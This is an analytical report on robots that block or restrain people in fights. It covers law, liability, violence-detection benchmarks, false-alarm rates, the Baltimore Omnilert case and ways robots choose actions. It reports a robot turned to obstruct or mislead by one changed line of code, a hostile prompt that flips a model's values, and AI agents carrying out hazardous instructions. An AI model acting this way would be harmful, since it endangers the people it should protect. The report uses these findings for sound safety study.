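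Newsom was defending the use of robots by trained police with a person at the controls, so his argument gives little support to a shop that wants its robot to tackle people by itself. The better objection to the Massachusetts clause is that it makes using a robot to hold someone for five seconds to stop a stabbing the same offence as using one to keep a woman prisoner.

Under Britain's Guard Dogs Act 1975, a business may not leave a guard dog loose on its premises unless a handler is there and has it under control. Legislators could similarly allow a robot to hold someone only when a human handler is present and in control of it. Massachusetts could also extend the waivers already in its bill to robots that have passed independent tests, which would at least create an incentive to run the tests.

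The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, worries more about the police. In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, Guariglia (2026) argues that Americans have no laws protecting them from armed police drones and robots. The EFF had earlier argued that banning deadly force, as San Francisco did in 2022, isn't enough. It wants laws to stop robots and drones from doing any bodily harm, including with pepper spray, Tasers and "kinetic strikes", and wants cities and states not to buy weaponised models.

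A ban on bodily harm would rule out police use of the school drones that ram people. It is less clear whether it would rule out a gentle hold, which can restrain a person without harming him. Bills also differ in whom they bind. According to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*, a Montana proposal would apply to local police as well.

### What the robot makers promised

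In 2022, six companies published an open letter pledging not to weaponise their robots. They were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree, the maker of the H2-X.

The pledge is aimed at people who add guns to robots built for other work. It doesn't address what a robot may do with its unmodified body. A humanoid that grabs a man with its hands or knees him in the stomach carries no weapon in the usual sense, so its maker can say it has kept the pledge. The pledge is also voluntary, and the companies wrote it when few humanoids could have overpowered a person.

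The Massachusetts definition of a weapon leaves the same gap. It covers a device "designed to threaten or cause death, incapacitation or physical injury to a person". A robot hand designed to carry packages doesn't fit, although a prosecutor might argue that a fist hardened for boxing does. Without the restraint clause, the bill would barely apply to robots that step in between people.

### Suing the owner, the operator or the maker

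Most places have no special law on robots that restrain people, so the ordinary rules apply. American constitutional limits on police force apply to the government and mostly not to private companies. Elizabeth Joh discusses private guards in *Private Security Robots, Artificial Intelligence, and Deadly Force* (2017). A shop's guard has hardly any special legal powers, and replacing him with a robot adds none. The robot's owner will mostly have to answer under tort law, which lets people claim compensation for civil wrongs, though the details vary from place to place.

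Suppose the robot in the corridor grabs the wrong man, the one who was shoved against the wall. It holds him for two minutes and breaks his wrist. He can't sue the robot, which owns nothing. He has to choose between the business that owns the robot, the person operating it and the company that made it.

Gripping someone without consent or legal justification is legally battery, though most people would call it assault. In tort law, assault means making someone expect immediate force, so a robot that lunges at someone and misses could also lead to a claim. Holding someone this way is also false imprisonment, and the person held can sue for it without showing any injury.

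Blocking someone's way is usually not imprisonment. In the English case *Bird v Jones* (1845), policemen stopped a man from walking on through a closed-off part of Hammersmith Bridge but left him free to go back the way he came, and the court decided that they had not imprisoned him. A robot that blocks a corridor does much the same if the person can turn back. Its owner could not rely on the case if the robot shut the person in a storeroom.

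These wrongs generally require intent, and a court will look for a person who had it. A remote operator who pressed the button that closed the robot's grip on a man intended to hold him, even if she was mistaken about who was attacking whom. She may have a defence if the mistake was reasonable.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the software made the decision. *Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, describes a range of human control: a person may steer the robot, watch it and be able to override it, or give it a goal and leave it to carry the goal out. The operator's share of the blame should shrink as her control does. A supervisor watching twelve robots with two seconds to veto a hold has very little control, and blaming her would excuse the company that gave her an impossible job.

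The owner of a robot that acts by itself is in some ways like a person who sets a trap. In *Katko v. Briney* (Iowa, 1971), a couple had rigged a shotgun to fire when anyone opened a bedroom door in their empty farmhouse. It badly injured the leg of a man who had come to steal old bottles, and the court upheld $30,000 in damages against them. Because the couple could not lawfully have shot him themselves for stealing bottles, they could not lawfully use a device to do it.

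By the same reasoning, an owner might be able to justify his robot holding someone if he could lawfully have held that person himself. A robot is also more discriminating than a shotgun triggered by a string. But a person in the corridor might have seen at once that the man was the victim, and the owner would have to explain why he left that judgement to a machine.

If the operator is an employee, her employer normally pays for wrongs she commits in the course of her work. A robot isn't an employee, so that rule doesn't cover its mistakes. The injured man would probably argue that the owner was negligent, meaning that its failure to take reasonable care caused his injury. He might show that the owner put the robot in a crowded shop when the manufacturer had tested it only in quiet offices. Earlier incidents would also help him. A guard reportedly said that the robot in Palo Alto had already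 hurt someone. An owner who knows this about its robot and keeps it running will struggle to show that it took reasonable care.

Failing to intervene can also lead to a claim. Unlike a passing stranger, a care home must take reasonable care of its residents, and a company can take on a duty by inviting people to rely on its protection. The faulty emergency button in Salt Lake Park could have led to a lawsuit, but the woman who was hurt would have had to prove that a working button would have brought help in time.

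The manufacturer is often the most attractive defendant, because it designed the robot and has money. In most American states a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. To prove that a design was defective, the injured man often has to show that a safer one was feasible, such as a grip that opens after 20 seconds. He needs experts to examine the software, and their fees may exceed the damages he could recover for a broken wrist.

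New European rules should make this easier. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still governs robots sold earlier. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured man must still prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused his injury. But a court can order the manufacturer to hand over evidence, and will presume that the robot was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect if one is likely but the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. It will also presume one if the robot didn't comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, such as one in the Machinery Regulation.

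Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects that appear after the sale, if these come from updates or from learning that the manufacturer controls. A maker can't avoid liability just by showing that rival robots make as many mistakes. Unless a country has opted out, the directive does allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That won't help a company that measured how often its robot grabs the wrong person and sold it anyway. (A company that never measured it may be tempted to try the defence, but the test is what anyone could have known.)

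The directive covers physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so a man who developed post-traumatic stress disorder after a robot pinned him could claim compensation. It does not cover the loss of liberty itself. If the robot holds an innocent man for two minutes and releases him shaken but unhurt, he has to rely on his country's law on unlawful confinement, and the directive does not make his case easier to prove.

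### May the person it seizes fight back?

A person restrained by a robot will probably resist before a court can rule on the restraint. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) examines when American law would let someone use force against a robot. The usual conditions for self-defence apply, but proportionality is easy to satisfy because the robot is property. The person may destroy it to avoid an injury that would not justify killing a human guard.

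A person defending himself against a robot need only reasonably believe that he is in danger. Zhu and colleagues think this standard should be lower than it is between people, because people can't read robots well. They cite *Rowe v. United States*, in which Rowe kicked a man and stepped back, and the man then came at him with a knife. The court took the step back as a sign that Rowe had withdrawn from the fight, which restored his right to defend himself. Most people understand a step back, but they don't know what it means when a robot pauses or loosens its fingers.

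Even a well-meant signal can frighten people. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, a legged robot bumps into someone at a blind corner and sits down, which its designers regard as a safe response. The person doesn't understand what it is doing and feels threatened. In another, a robot quietly follows a tired pedestrian at night, at a distance it has calculated to be polite, and then speeds up to pass. Zhu and colleagues think that hitting either robot could be lawful, even though neither is meant to harm anyone. A robot rushing down a corridor to shield a victim would look far more alarming, and even the victim might hit it.

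Zhu and colleagues wrote about robots with everyday jobs such as delivery. They left robots that protect people to future work, noting that the legal justification may be much narrower in their case. A real attacker has a weaker claim to self-defence than a frightened pedestrian, because people generally have no right to resist lawful force. Breaking the robot's arm to go on beating someone isn't self-defence. The attacker has a stronger claim if the robot keeps hold of him once the danger has passed, or leans on him until he can't breathe. In Massachusetts, if H.5444 became law as drafted, he might argue that the hold was illegal from the start and that he was entitled to break it.

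Bystanders may also intervene. A woman who arrives late may see only a robot pinning a man to the floor. If she reasonably believes he is in danger, she can lawfully smash the robot to free him, even though he may be the attacker.

Zhu and colleagues want robot companies to announce publicly that a person's physical safety always matters more than the robot's, even if the robot is destroyed. This would help someone a robot has seized by mistake, but attackers would know it too. A robot could also explain aloud why it is holding a person and what will make it let go. Zhu and colleagues point out that spoken explanations fail in noisy places and with people who don't speak the robot's language. Someone in a fight may also not be listening.

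## Can a robot tell an assault from play, care or self-defence?

The rules on force, restraint and liability all depend on knowing what is happening. A robot that restrains someone may be defending a victim or breaking up a game. It has to work out which from its cameras and microphones, often in a few seconds.

To tell an assault from play, care or self-defence, a robot has to get at least four things right. The first is whether anyone made contact. From behind, a punch that stops short looks much like one that lands. The robot must then judge whether the contact is hostile, since play and care can look like assault. Two teenagers wrestling on a sofa may grab, pin and yell at each other. A carer lifting a resident out of bed may grip her under the arms while she cries out from hip pain.

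The robot must also identify who is attacking whom. If a woman breaks free of a man's grip by hitting him in the face, a robot that turns round at that moment sees only her punch. A plain-clothes police officer arresting a shoplifter looks like a man assaulting a stranger. The robot could see exactly who grabbed whom and still reach the wrong conclusion, because it doesn't know he is an officer.

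Finally, the robot has to predict whether the attack will continue. Two men standing apart and breathing hard may have finished fighting, or one may be about to pick up a bottle.

A single mistake can make the robot hold the wrong person, or hold somebody for no reason. If a system got each of the four judgements right 95% of the time, and its mistakes were unrelated, it would get all four right only about 81% of the time.

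### How well do current systems do?

Researchers have worked longest on the crudest version of the problem, detecting whether a clip contains violence at all. In a student poster, *AI-Based Physical Aggression Detection for Video Surveillance Systems*, Shaikh reports accuracies of 96–99% on hockey fights and film scenes, but these drop by 20–30% when the footage comes from a different collection.

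Newer systems use video-language models, which take a clip and a written question and reply in words. *Frugal Federated Learning for Violence Detection* (2025) found that these models detected violence well on one standard dataset without extra training, though accuracy varied between sets of surveillance footage.

The best evidence on whether models can tell who is attacking whom is much less encouraging. *A3Bench* (Baker, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on about 15,000 multiple-choice questions about 2,683 real clips. The best model got 47% right, while human volunteers got 83.5%. On questions that required understanding the whole event (who did what to whom), with four to eight answer choices, the models averaged 27%.

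The kinds of mistakes the models made are more worrying for use in a robot than their overall results. When the researchers described a person in the clip and asked for that person's role, the models labelled 37% of victims and 32% of bystanders as aggressors. Baker and colleagues think the models are more likely to label someone an aggressor if that person is close to the action or easy to see. A robot that used one of these models to decide whom to hold would often hold the person it was supposed to protect.

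The strongest models available in late 2026 were not among the 17, so the scores probably understate what is now possible. But size alone didn't help much. A model with 72 billion parameters beat the 7-billion version by about three points, and GPT 5.1, the only closed commercial model in the test, scored 41%. Six models averaged 45.3% when told to work through the participants' roles before answering, up from 42.5%. The footage was usually clear enough, since the people who labelled it disagreed about who was attacking whom in fewer than 5% of the cases they cross-checked.

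Models also mistake harmless behaviour for aggression. Baker and colleagues asked four of the better models to describe how socially appropriate the behaviour in a clip was. Most recognised 78–90% of the aggressive clips but were right about 60% or fewer of the harmless ones. *Federated Learning for Video Violence Detection* (2025) found the opposite bias in models sorting surveillance footage into types of crime, which tended to answer "normal" when uncertain. The wording of the question and the mix of footage may well determine which way a model is biased. A care home therefore can't assume that its robot will err on the side of caution, whether that means intervening or holding back.

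### Do the clips resemble what a robot sees?

The clips in *A3Bench* average under six seconds and show only the relevant interaction. About five in six contain aggression. A robot in a corridor sees hours of people walking past and has to detect when such an interaction starts. Much of the footage in this field comes from fixed cameras that look down on the whole scene, whereas a robot sees it from the side, with people blocking its view.

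*EgoSafe* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the robot's view, with 250 staged incidents, including thefts and physical fights, filmed in the first person on a phone in places such as narrow corridors and dim pathways. The researchers asked models to work out what had happened while something blocked the view. People scored 89.9 out of 100 for reasoning, GPT-5 scored 74.6 and the best open model scored 52.9. The gap between GPT-5 and people is uncertain, because GPT-5 marked the models' answers, including its own, while the people took a multiple-choice test.

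Shaking the picture lowered the score of one open model, Qwen3-VL, from 57 to 37, and deep darkness lowered it to 33. These drops are not strong evidence that a moving robot would see badly, because mirroring the picture, which removes no information, also lowered the score, to 41. The researchers generated new questions for each version of a clip, so harder questions may explain part of every drop.

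Models were also overconfident. GPT-5's confidence differed from its accuracy by 28.5 points on average, compared with about 20 for people, and the gap was much larger for the open models. A robot that reports 90% confidence may therefore be right far less often.

A robot has some advantages over a model watching a clip. It can move when somebody's back blocks its view, and it may have watched the same two people for the past ten minutes.

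### Can people see violence coming?

To prevent the first punch, a robot has to predict it. People are only moderately good at this. In *What happens next?* (2004), Troscianko, Holmes and colleagues showed 100 CCTV scenes of British streets to 50 professionals and 50 novices. Eighteen scenes led to fights or vandalism, and another 18 looked similar but led to nothing. Observers could distinguish these two sets to some extent, mainly from gestures and body position, and the professionals did no better than the novices. *Predicting criminal incidents on the basis of non-verbal behaviour*, by Crundall and Eyre-Jackson, reports that on these 36 scenes camera operators were right 69.5% of the time and students 72%.

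Results were worse in another experiment, which Jarrett (2010) describes in *Predicting when a crime is about to take place on CCTV*. The 12 operators classified 55.5% of clips correctly and the 12 novices 46.5%, so neither group did better than guessing. In *Patterns of saliency and semantic features*, Peng, Burling and colleagues (2024) cite other research in which operators outperformed novices, so the evidence on whether experience helps is mixed.

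Crundall and Eyre-Jackson tested 30 police officers and 30 members of the public on clips that stopped just before a crime, such as the moment before a first punch, and on similar clips with no crime. Participants correctly judged 73% of the crime clips and 65% of the others. The police were much more inclined than the public to predict a crime, whether or not one was coming. They may have learned on the job that a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed assault. This tendency makes sense for an officer who walks over to look, but less sense for a robot that physically restrains people.

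The people who best predicted crime and antisocial behaviour seem to have paid attention to relationships. Grant and Williams (2011), in *The importance of perceiving social contexts when predicting crime and antisocial behaviour*, found that accurate observers worked out who belonged with whom, and watched the faces of people who were alone and the bodies of people who were interacting. A robot that had seen two teenagers arrive together, laughing, would have useful evidence that their wrestling was play. The same evidence would be weaker for a couple, since people also assault those they arrive with.

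These experiments make prediction easier in one way by showing observers the right scene. *Looking for trouble* points out that a working operator first has to choose which of many screens to watch. A robot likewise has to be facing the right way. The experiments also tested only whether observers could predict the first blow. Predicting a second shove is probably easier once a man has shoved somebody, but none of these studies tested that.

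Hidden weapons are even harder to recognise. According to the review *The critical role of threat detection and movement behavior assessment*, both police and untrained observers are poor at judging who is concealing one. A robot that learned from their judgements would presumably be no better.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a far more accurate system would raise mostly false alarms if assaults are rare among the physical contacts it sees. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 contacts is an assault (the base rate). Suppose also that the system catches 95% of assaults and correctly clears 99% of harmless contacts, which would be remarkable by the standards of *A3Bench*. It would still raise about 105 false alarms for every assault it caught.

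Out of a million contacts, 100 are assaults, and the system catches 95 of them. It also raises false alarms for 1% of the 999,900 harmless contacts, which is 9,999 false alarms. That makes about 105 false alarms for every assault caught, so about 0.9% of alarms are correct.

The base rate is an assumption, but it seems reasonable given the survey of assisted-living homes in New York State, in which 4.4% of residents were involved in physical aggression in a month. If people touch each of 100 residents 50 times a day, that is 150,000 contacts a month. With one assault for each resident involved, about 1 in 34,000 contacts would be an assault. With ten each, it would be about 1 in 3,400.

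If 1 in 10,000 contacts is an assault, a system that catches 95% of assaults can misjudge only about 1 in 10,500 harmless contacts if half of its alarms are to be correct. If it instead performed like the better models on Baker and colleagues' open-ended question, catching 85% of assaults but clearing only 60% of harmless contacts, it would raise about 4,700 false alarms for each assault it caught. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because most everyday contacts, such as handshakes, are easier to judge than the harmless clips in a benchmark about aggression.

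### What more evidence buys, and what it costs

A robot can collect more evidence before it acts on an alarm. Suppose its microphone picks up shouting or crying in 80% of the assaults the camera has flagged, but in only 5% of the false alarms. The robot next watches for another three seconds, then asks whether everyone is all right. Suppose each of these last two steps clears 90% of the remaining false alarms, but also wrongly drops 10% of the remaining assaults. The table applies these invented rates to the same million contacts.

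| Evidence so far | Assaults still flagged, out of 100 | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Plus microphone | 76 | 500 | 13% |
| Plus three more seconds | 68 | 50 | 58% |
| Plus a question | 62 | 5 | 92% |

The alarms become reliable, but the robot now misses 38 assaults in 100 instead of 5. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that each new piece of evidence is just as useful for contacts the camera has already mistaken for assaults. Many of those contacts will be play-fighting, which is loud. If the microphone picked up shouting in half of the false alarms, the final figure would fall from 92% to 55%.

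Existing software gains little from sound. Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke (2026), in *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?*, built a system that judged 799 clips from descriptions of what other programs had detected in the images and sound. Adding sound events raised its score by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two people who judged the same clips relied on sound or speech for most of the violent ones, so software may be able to gain more from them.

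Better evidence supports taking longer to look. Professional Security describes a study in which trained camera operators from Manchester took slightly longer than untrained observers to decide whether a scene was suspicious, and were much more consistent on ambiguous footage. Howard, Troscianko and colleagues (2013), in *Waiting strategy helps street camera operators*, call this putting accuracy over speed. Crundall and Eyre-Jackson also found signs that the public did about as well as the police when the last frame stayed on the screen for three seconds, but less well when the screen went black at once, though that difference was only marginally significant.

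A robot can easily ask people what they are doing, and a carer can explain that she is only lifting someone. But an attacker can claim to be messing about, his victim may agree out of fear, and a resident with dementia may sincerely believe that the carer washing her is attacking her. Asking probably helps most when the robot asks the person who seems to be getting hurt and checks whether anybody stops. The robot can infer little from silence, since the person may be deaf or unable to breathe.

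If the robot watches for three seconds and takes perhaps four more to ask a question and hear the answer, an attacker has time to throw several more punches or fatally stab the victim. Cooney and colleagues note that human victims also lose time working out what is happening. The delay does less harm if the robot uses it to call for help and move closer.

### A false alarm in Baltimore County

Having a person check alarms, as is often proposed, does not always stop a false one from putting someone in danger. Baltimore County's schools had several people checking alarms on October 20, 2025, when police drew their guns on a student who was holding a bag of crisps.

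The schools use Omnilert, a system that searches security camera images for guns. That evening Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with friends, eating Doritos after football practice. The software put the probability of a firearm at 90%, according to a lawsuit described in *What is Omnilert?* (Matthews, 2026). Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the images and passed the alert on.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 safety staff and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported it anyway to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon. The lawsuit alleges that officers made four teenagers kneel, handcuffed them and searched them.

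The principal had not noticed the cancellation. The state's inspector general for education found that enlarging the image on a phone could make a user miss the message, according to The Baltimore Banner. Fifteen people had received the alert, and each could help check it but could also act on it without knowing that someone else had cleared it.

So the first human check agreed with the software, the second correctly overruled it, and then a third person undid the correction. Better software might not have prevented this, but the base rate made it more likely that something like it would happen eventually. Matthews reports that monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts then forwarded to the schools required a call to the police. Together, those figures mean that fewer than 1 in 2,500 flags needed the police. (The rest weren't all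 mistakes, since some involved replica weapons or objects worth a closer look.)

The system may also have missed a real gun. A student injured in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville is suing Omnilert, alleging that its software was running but failed to detect the gunman's weapon. No court has ruled on that claim.

With a robot, the check that worked would be almost as worrying as the one that failed. It took two minutes, which is quick for a review by several people, but most of a fight may be over by then. If a robot had seized Allen at 7:04, it would have held him for two minutes before the cancellation came. The cancellation also went to people's phones. A robot would have to receive it directly and let go without waiting for someone to read a message.

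The four students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers in November 2026. They allege that the schools used the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*).

### Who gets misjudged most?

Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector general concluded that the software showed no bias, because it analyses moving objects and not a person's race or gender. That doesn't rule out bias, because software that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about people with dark skin, for example if it detects their hands less accurately in poor light. Checking for this would require comparing false alarms between groups of students, and The Baltimore Banner's account of the report mentions no such comparison.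 Davis also asked whether the principal would have raised the alarm if the boys had been white, a question that inspecting the software can't answer.

Direct evidence on robots is no better. Perlo and colleagues give no error rates to support their warning about biased peacekeeping robots. Baker and colleagues describe people by their clothes and deliberately leave out race, gender and age. This protects privacy, but it means their published results don't show whether models mistake Black victims for aggressors more often than white ones.

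The footage also shows a narrow range of people. The identifiable people in *A3Bench* are mostly men and mostly adults, and those in Peng and colleagues' street clips are mostly young white men. A system that performs well on these clips might do much worse with wrestling eight-year-olds or two women in their eighties.

There seems to be even less evidence on disability. A robot might misread a man whose arm jerks involuntarily, or two deaf friends signing fast and close together. These examples are guesses, which a developer could check by filming volunteers.

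Equal error rates wouldn't spread false alarms equally either, because some people are touched more often than others. Suppose that a robot wrongly flags 1% of harmless contacts, whoever is involved. A resident who can dress and wash himself might have five contacts a day, which would mean one false alarm every 20 days. His neighbour, who needs help with everything, might have 50, which would mean one every other day.

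## How could a robot choose between watching, speaking, blocking and holding?

Suppose a robot's software estimates a 60% chance that the shove in the corridor is a real assault. The robot still needs a way to choose an action based on that estimate. It could follow fixed rules, predict the outcome of each action, use a language model to apply written principles, or refer the decision to a person elsewhere. Researchers have built versions of all four, but have tested them on virtual holes, office chores and science-fiction plots rather than fights.

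### Fixed rules

A robot with fixed rules checks a list of conditions and gives the response assigned to whichever one is met. Shim and Arkin, in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, describe such a robot, which sits in on sessions between people with Parkinson's disease and their carers. Parkinson's can leave a face almost blank, so carers may misread what patients feel. The robot is supposed to intervene when either person's dignity is at risk. The governor Arkin had earlier designed for military robots could only give permission to fire, whereas this one has to choose among several responses.

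The software turns sensor readings into true-or-false statements and checks them against six if-then rules. For the rule on yelling, it measures the average loudness of the patient's voice in the first few minutes. If he later stays a set number of decibels above that average for a set time, the robot turns its head towards him and says something like "Let's calm down now." The other rules cover foul language, interruptions, long silences, leaving the seat and risks to safety. When several rules apply at once, the robot puts safety first and breaks ties at random. It doesn't repeat a response that has failed.

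This robot responds only with words or gestures, so it never blocks or holds anyone. There is little evidence that it works. An expert in occupational therapy reviewed the rules and asked for changes, such as wording that wouldn't blame patients, but Shim and Arkin had not yet tried the system with patients.

Fixed rules are useful because a care-home manager can read them and find out afterwards which one made the robot act. But they typically fail in situations their author didn't foresee. For example, a patient who is being choked makes little noise, so unless the safety rule covered choking, the robot would classify him as withdrawn. It could then tell him a joke, which is one of its approved responses to a withdrawn patient.

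### Predicting what each action would do

A writer for the magazine Elektor raised a similar objection with the roboticist Alan Winfield, arguing that nobody can hard-code a response to every situation. Winfield replied that his team hard-codes only how the robot chooses among alternatives. The robot predicts the outcome of each one by simulating itself and its surroundings.

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, tested this with small wheeled robots in an arena 2.2 metres long. One robot, H, stood in for a person and drove straight towards a virtual hole that it couldn't sense. Every half-second, software on a second robot, A (for Asimov), simulated about 30 possible moves, looking ten seconds ahead, and estimated the danger to both robots.

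In the paper's worked example, danger runs from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If the robot stands still, the danger to it is 0 but the danger to the person is 10, because she falls into the hole. If it drives into her path, they collide at low speed and the danger to each is 4. The robot picks the action that is least dangerous for her, so here it drives into her path. If she is equally safe whatever it does, it picks an action that is safe for itself.

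This is a small-scale version of blocking. A drove in front of H, H's collision avoidance made it turn away, and A saved H in every run. The researchers then added a second H-robot at the same distance from the hole. Winfield (2014) reports 33 runs of this version in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Towards an Ethical Robot*. A saved one of the two robots in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

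In videos of the failures, A set off towards one robot, detected the danger to the other, changed course and ran out of time, although it could have saved either. Its software chose again every half-second without regard to its earlier choice. Winfield and colleagues had left out a tie-breaking rule because they thought such a rule should rest on ethics, not engineering. A's rescues succeeded only because small differences in position or timing made it detect one danger first.

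A robot between two angry men could switch back and forth in the same way, blocking one and then the other. It could instead pick one at random, as Shim and Arkin's robot does with tied rules, and keep blocking him for a second or two. That would be risky if the other man pulled out a knife in that time.

This design fails when its predictions are wrong. A's software assumed that H would keep going in a straight line, which people in a fight rarely do, and an external tracking system supplied the position of everything. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) describes four experiments with humanoids, again with a robot standing in for the person. Science News Explores' *Teaching robots right from wrong* reports that one of Winfield's colleagues was also working on letting the robot call out or raise an arm before it stepped in. The other robot could then stop, or answer that it knew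 what it was doing, which would avoid some unnecessary blocks.

AI models have a related weakness in judging whether an action is safe. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested models on short written scenarios based on hospital injury reports. Three leading models picked the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average, but the top score for judging whether a given action was safe was only 74%. Newer models probably do better, but a robot that detects danger well and misjudges its own actions could easily make a fight worse.

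### One changed line of code

Winfield later published a warning about his own approach. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) describes an experiment in which a 60 cm humanoid helped another robot, which stood in for a person, choose between two buttons. The helper knew which button carried a reward and waved its arms to point it out whenever the other robot headed for the wrong one.

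The researchers then changed the single line of code that scored the outcomes. One change made the helper go for the rewarded button itself and get in the player's way. Another, in effect a minus sign, made it direct the player to the wrong button. The software that predicted the player's behaviour was the same in all three versions. A similar change could make software designed to keep a violent man away from his wife stop her from reaching the front door.

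Vanderelst and Winfield worry about dishonest manufacturers, about settings that an owner or technician can change, and most of all about hackers. As a safeguard, they consider having the robot authenticate its ethical rules with a secure server and run without those rules if the check fails. A protective robot that failed the check should also lose the ability to block and hold, but still be able to call for help.

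They expect determined hackers to get past such safeguards, and they seriously doubt that it is wise to build ethical decisions into safety-critical robots. This seems too strong, since an owner could also order a robot with no ethical rules to hold someone. But their concern is a good reason not to give a robot a strong grip unless its job requires one.

### Written principles

Engineers can write a robot's principles in ordinary language and include them in every request to a language model, which then checks whether a proposed action would break any of them. Researchers at Google DeepMind call such a list of principles a robot constitution.

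*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early set of rules for a fleet of office robots that proposed their own chores. The rules kept Asimov's ban on injuring people but dropped his clause against allowing harm "through inaction". They also barred any task involving people or animals, so a robot that followed them could do nothing about a fight.

The model checked each proposed chore against the constitution. In a sample of 259 chores, the researchers judged 31 to be unsafe or unfeasible. The model rejected 17 of these, and human operators caught the other 14. But in test scenes with sharp objects, lifelike toy animals and people, using the constitution both to propose chores and to check them raised the share of acceptable proposals from 18% to 83%.

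Later constitutions came from data. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used AI models to edit ordinary photographs into dangerous scenes and then write rules to prevent the harm. With the best constitution, a model agreed with people 84.3% of the time about whether an instruction was undesirable. Under one of the generated lists, the robot must seek help if a situation becomes unsafe and obtain consent before performing any action. In the corridor, a robot following that list would send an alert but could not hold the attacker, because he won't consent. Read strictly, the consent rule would also forbid blocking him.

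A companion study, *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), used decisions that robots and AI systems face in science fiction to compare a model's judgments of which responses were acceptable with those of three human raters. Agreement was 79.4% without a constitution and 95.8% with one. With a hostile prompt to swap good and bad, agreement was 23.3% without a constitution and 92.3% with one.

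These figures overstate the benefit of the constitutions. They cover only the 189 of 264 responses on which all the raters agreed, which are probably the easier ones. The model also had to answer a vaguer question when it had no constitution. No single constitution achieved both of the best scores. An amended version of Asimov's laws reached 95.8% but fell to 45% under the hostile prompt. The 92.3% came from a list of 128 rules that runs to about 309,000 characters, the length of a short novel, and processing it would slow a robot's response to a fight.

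Small changes in a rule's wording can also determine whether a robot intervenes at all. One rule in *SciFi-Benchmark* allowed a robot to start violence only in immediate self-defence. The software that amends rules identified this as a loophole and amended it to forbid self-defence "if it poses any risk of harm to a human". That is sensible for a robot protecting itself, but if the rule also covered defending other people, it would forbid every hold and most blocks. In the other study, amendment loosened Asimov's absolute ban on injury to an instruction to minimise harm, so that a robot could perform life-saving surgery.

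With this design, a model typically fails by recognising a hazard and going ahead anyway. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in one simulated household test, AI agents rejected only 5–10% of hazardous instructions. In another, even models with strong perception refused almost none. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of rule-following and yes-or-no judgements don't adequately show whether a model makes safe decisions. This is a fair criticism of both constitution studies, especially for a robot that has to choose among six levels of intervention.

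Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, can safely stop a robot if someone comes too close (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). With that feature on, a robot would presumably stop as it reached the two men in the corridor. The company also forbids customers to use the model for safety-critical work, including in healthcare (Google DeepMind, 2026, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*). A care home that relied on it to break up fights would violate those terms.

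### Putting numbers on the choice

Whichever design a robot uses, its choices imply some view of how likely an assault is and how much harm each response would do. A simple formula makes that view explicit:

net benefit = p(eH − c) − (1 − p)w

Here p is the probability that the assault is real, and H is the harm at stake. The response prevents a share e of that harm, but itself causes harm c if the assault is real and harm w if it isn't. Watching has a net benefit of zero. The table uses invented inputs, with H set at 100.

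| Response | e | c | w | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speak | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 21p − 1 |
| Block | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 56p − 8 |
| Hold | 0.8 | 15 | 60 | 125p − 60 |

Speaking is better than watching when 21p − 1 is above zero, which means p is above about 0.05. Blocking is better than speaking when 56p − 8 exceeds 21p − 1, which means p is above 0.20. Holding is better than blocking when p is above about 0.75. The robot in the corridor should therefore block, since its p is 0.60. When assaults are rare, most alarms are false, so a camera alarm alone will often not justify even speaking.

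Holding becomes better than watching at p = 0.48, but it becomes better than blocking only at a much higher p. A robot that compared holding only with watching would therefore hold people far too readily.

Nobody has measured these inputs for a real robot, and changing one of them can move the thresholds a long way:

| Change | Speak above | Block above | Hold above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
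| Minor harm at stake (H = 20) | 0.20 | 0.64 | Never |
| Deadly harm at stake (H = 1,000) | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Frail person (w = 120 for holding) | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| Blocking works better (e = 0.7) | 0.05 | 0.13 | Never |

The robot never holds anyone when the harm at stake is minor, which is roughly what the legal condition of proportionality requires. The last row matters most for designers because it shows that if blocking prevented 70% of the harm, holding would not be worth the harm it causes, even when the assault was certain. Finding out how well blocking works may therefore be more useful than building a better grip.

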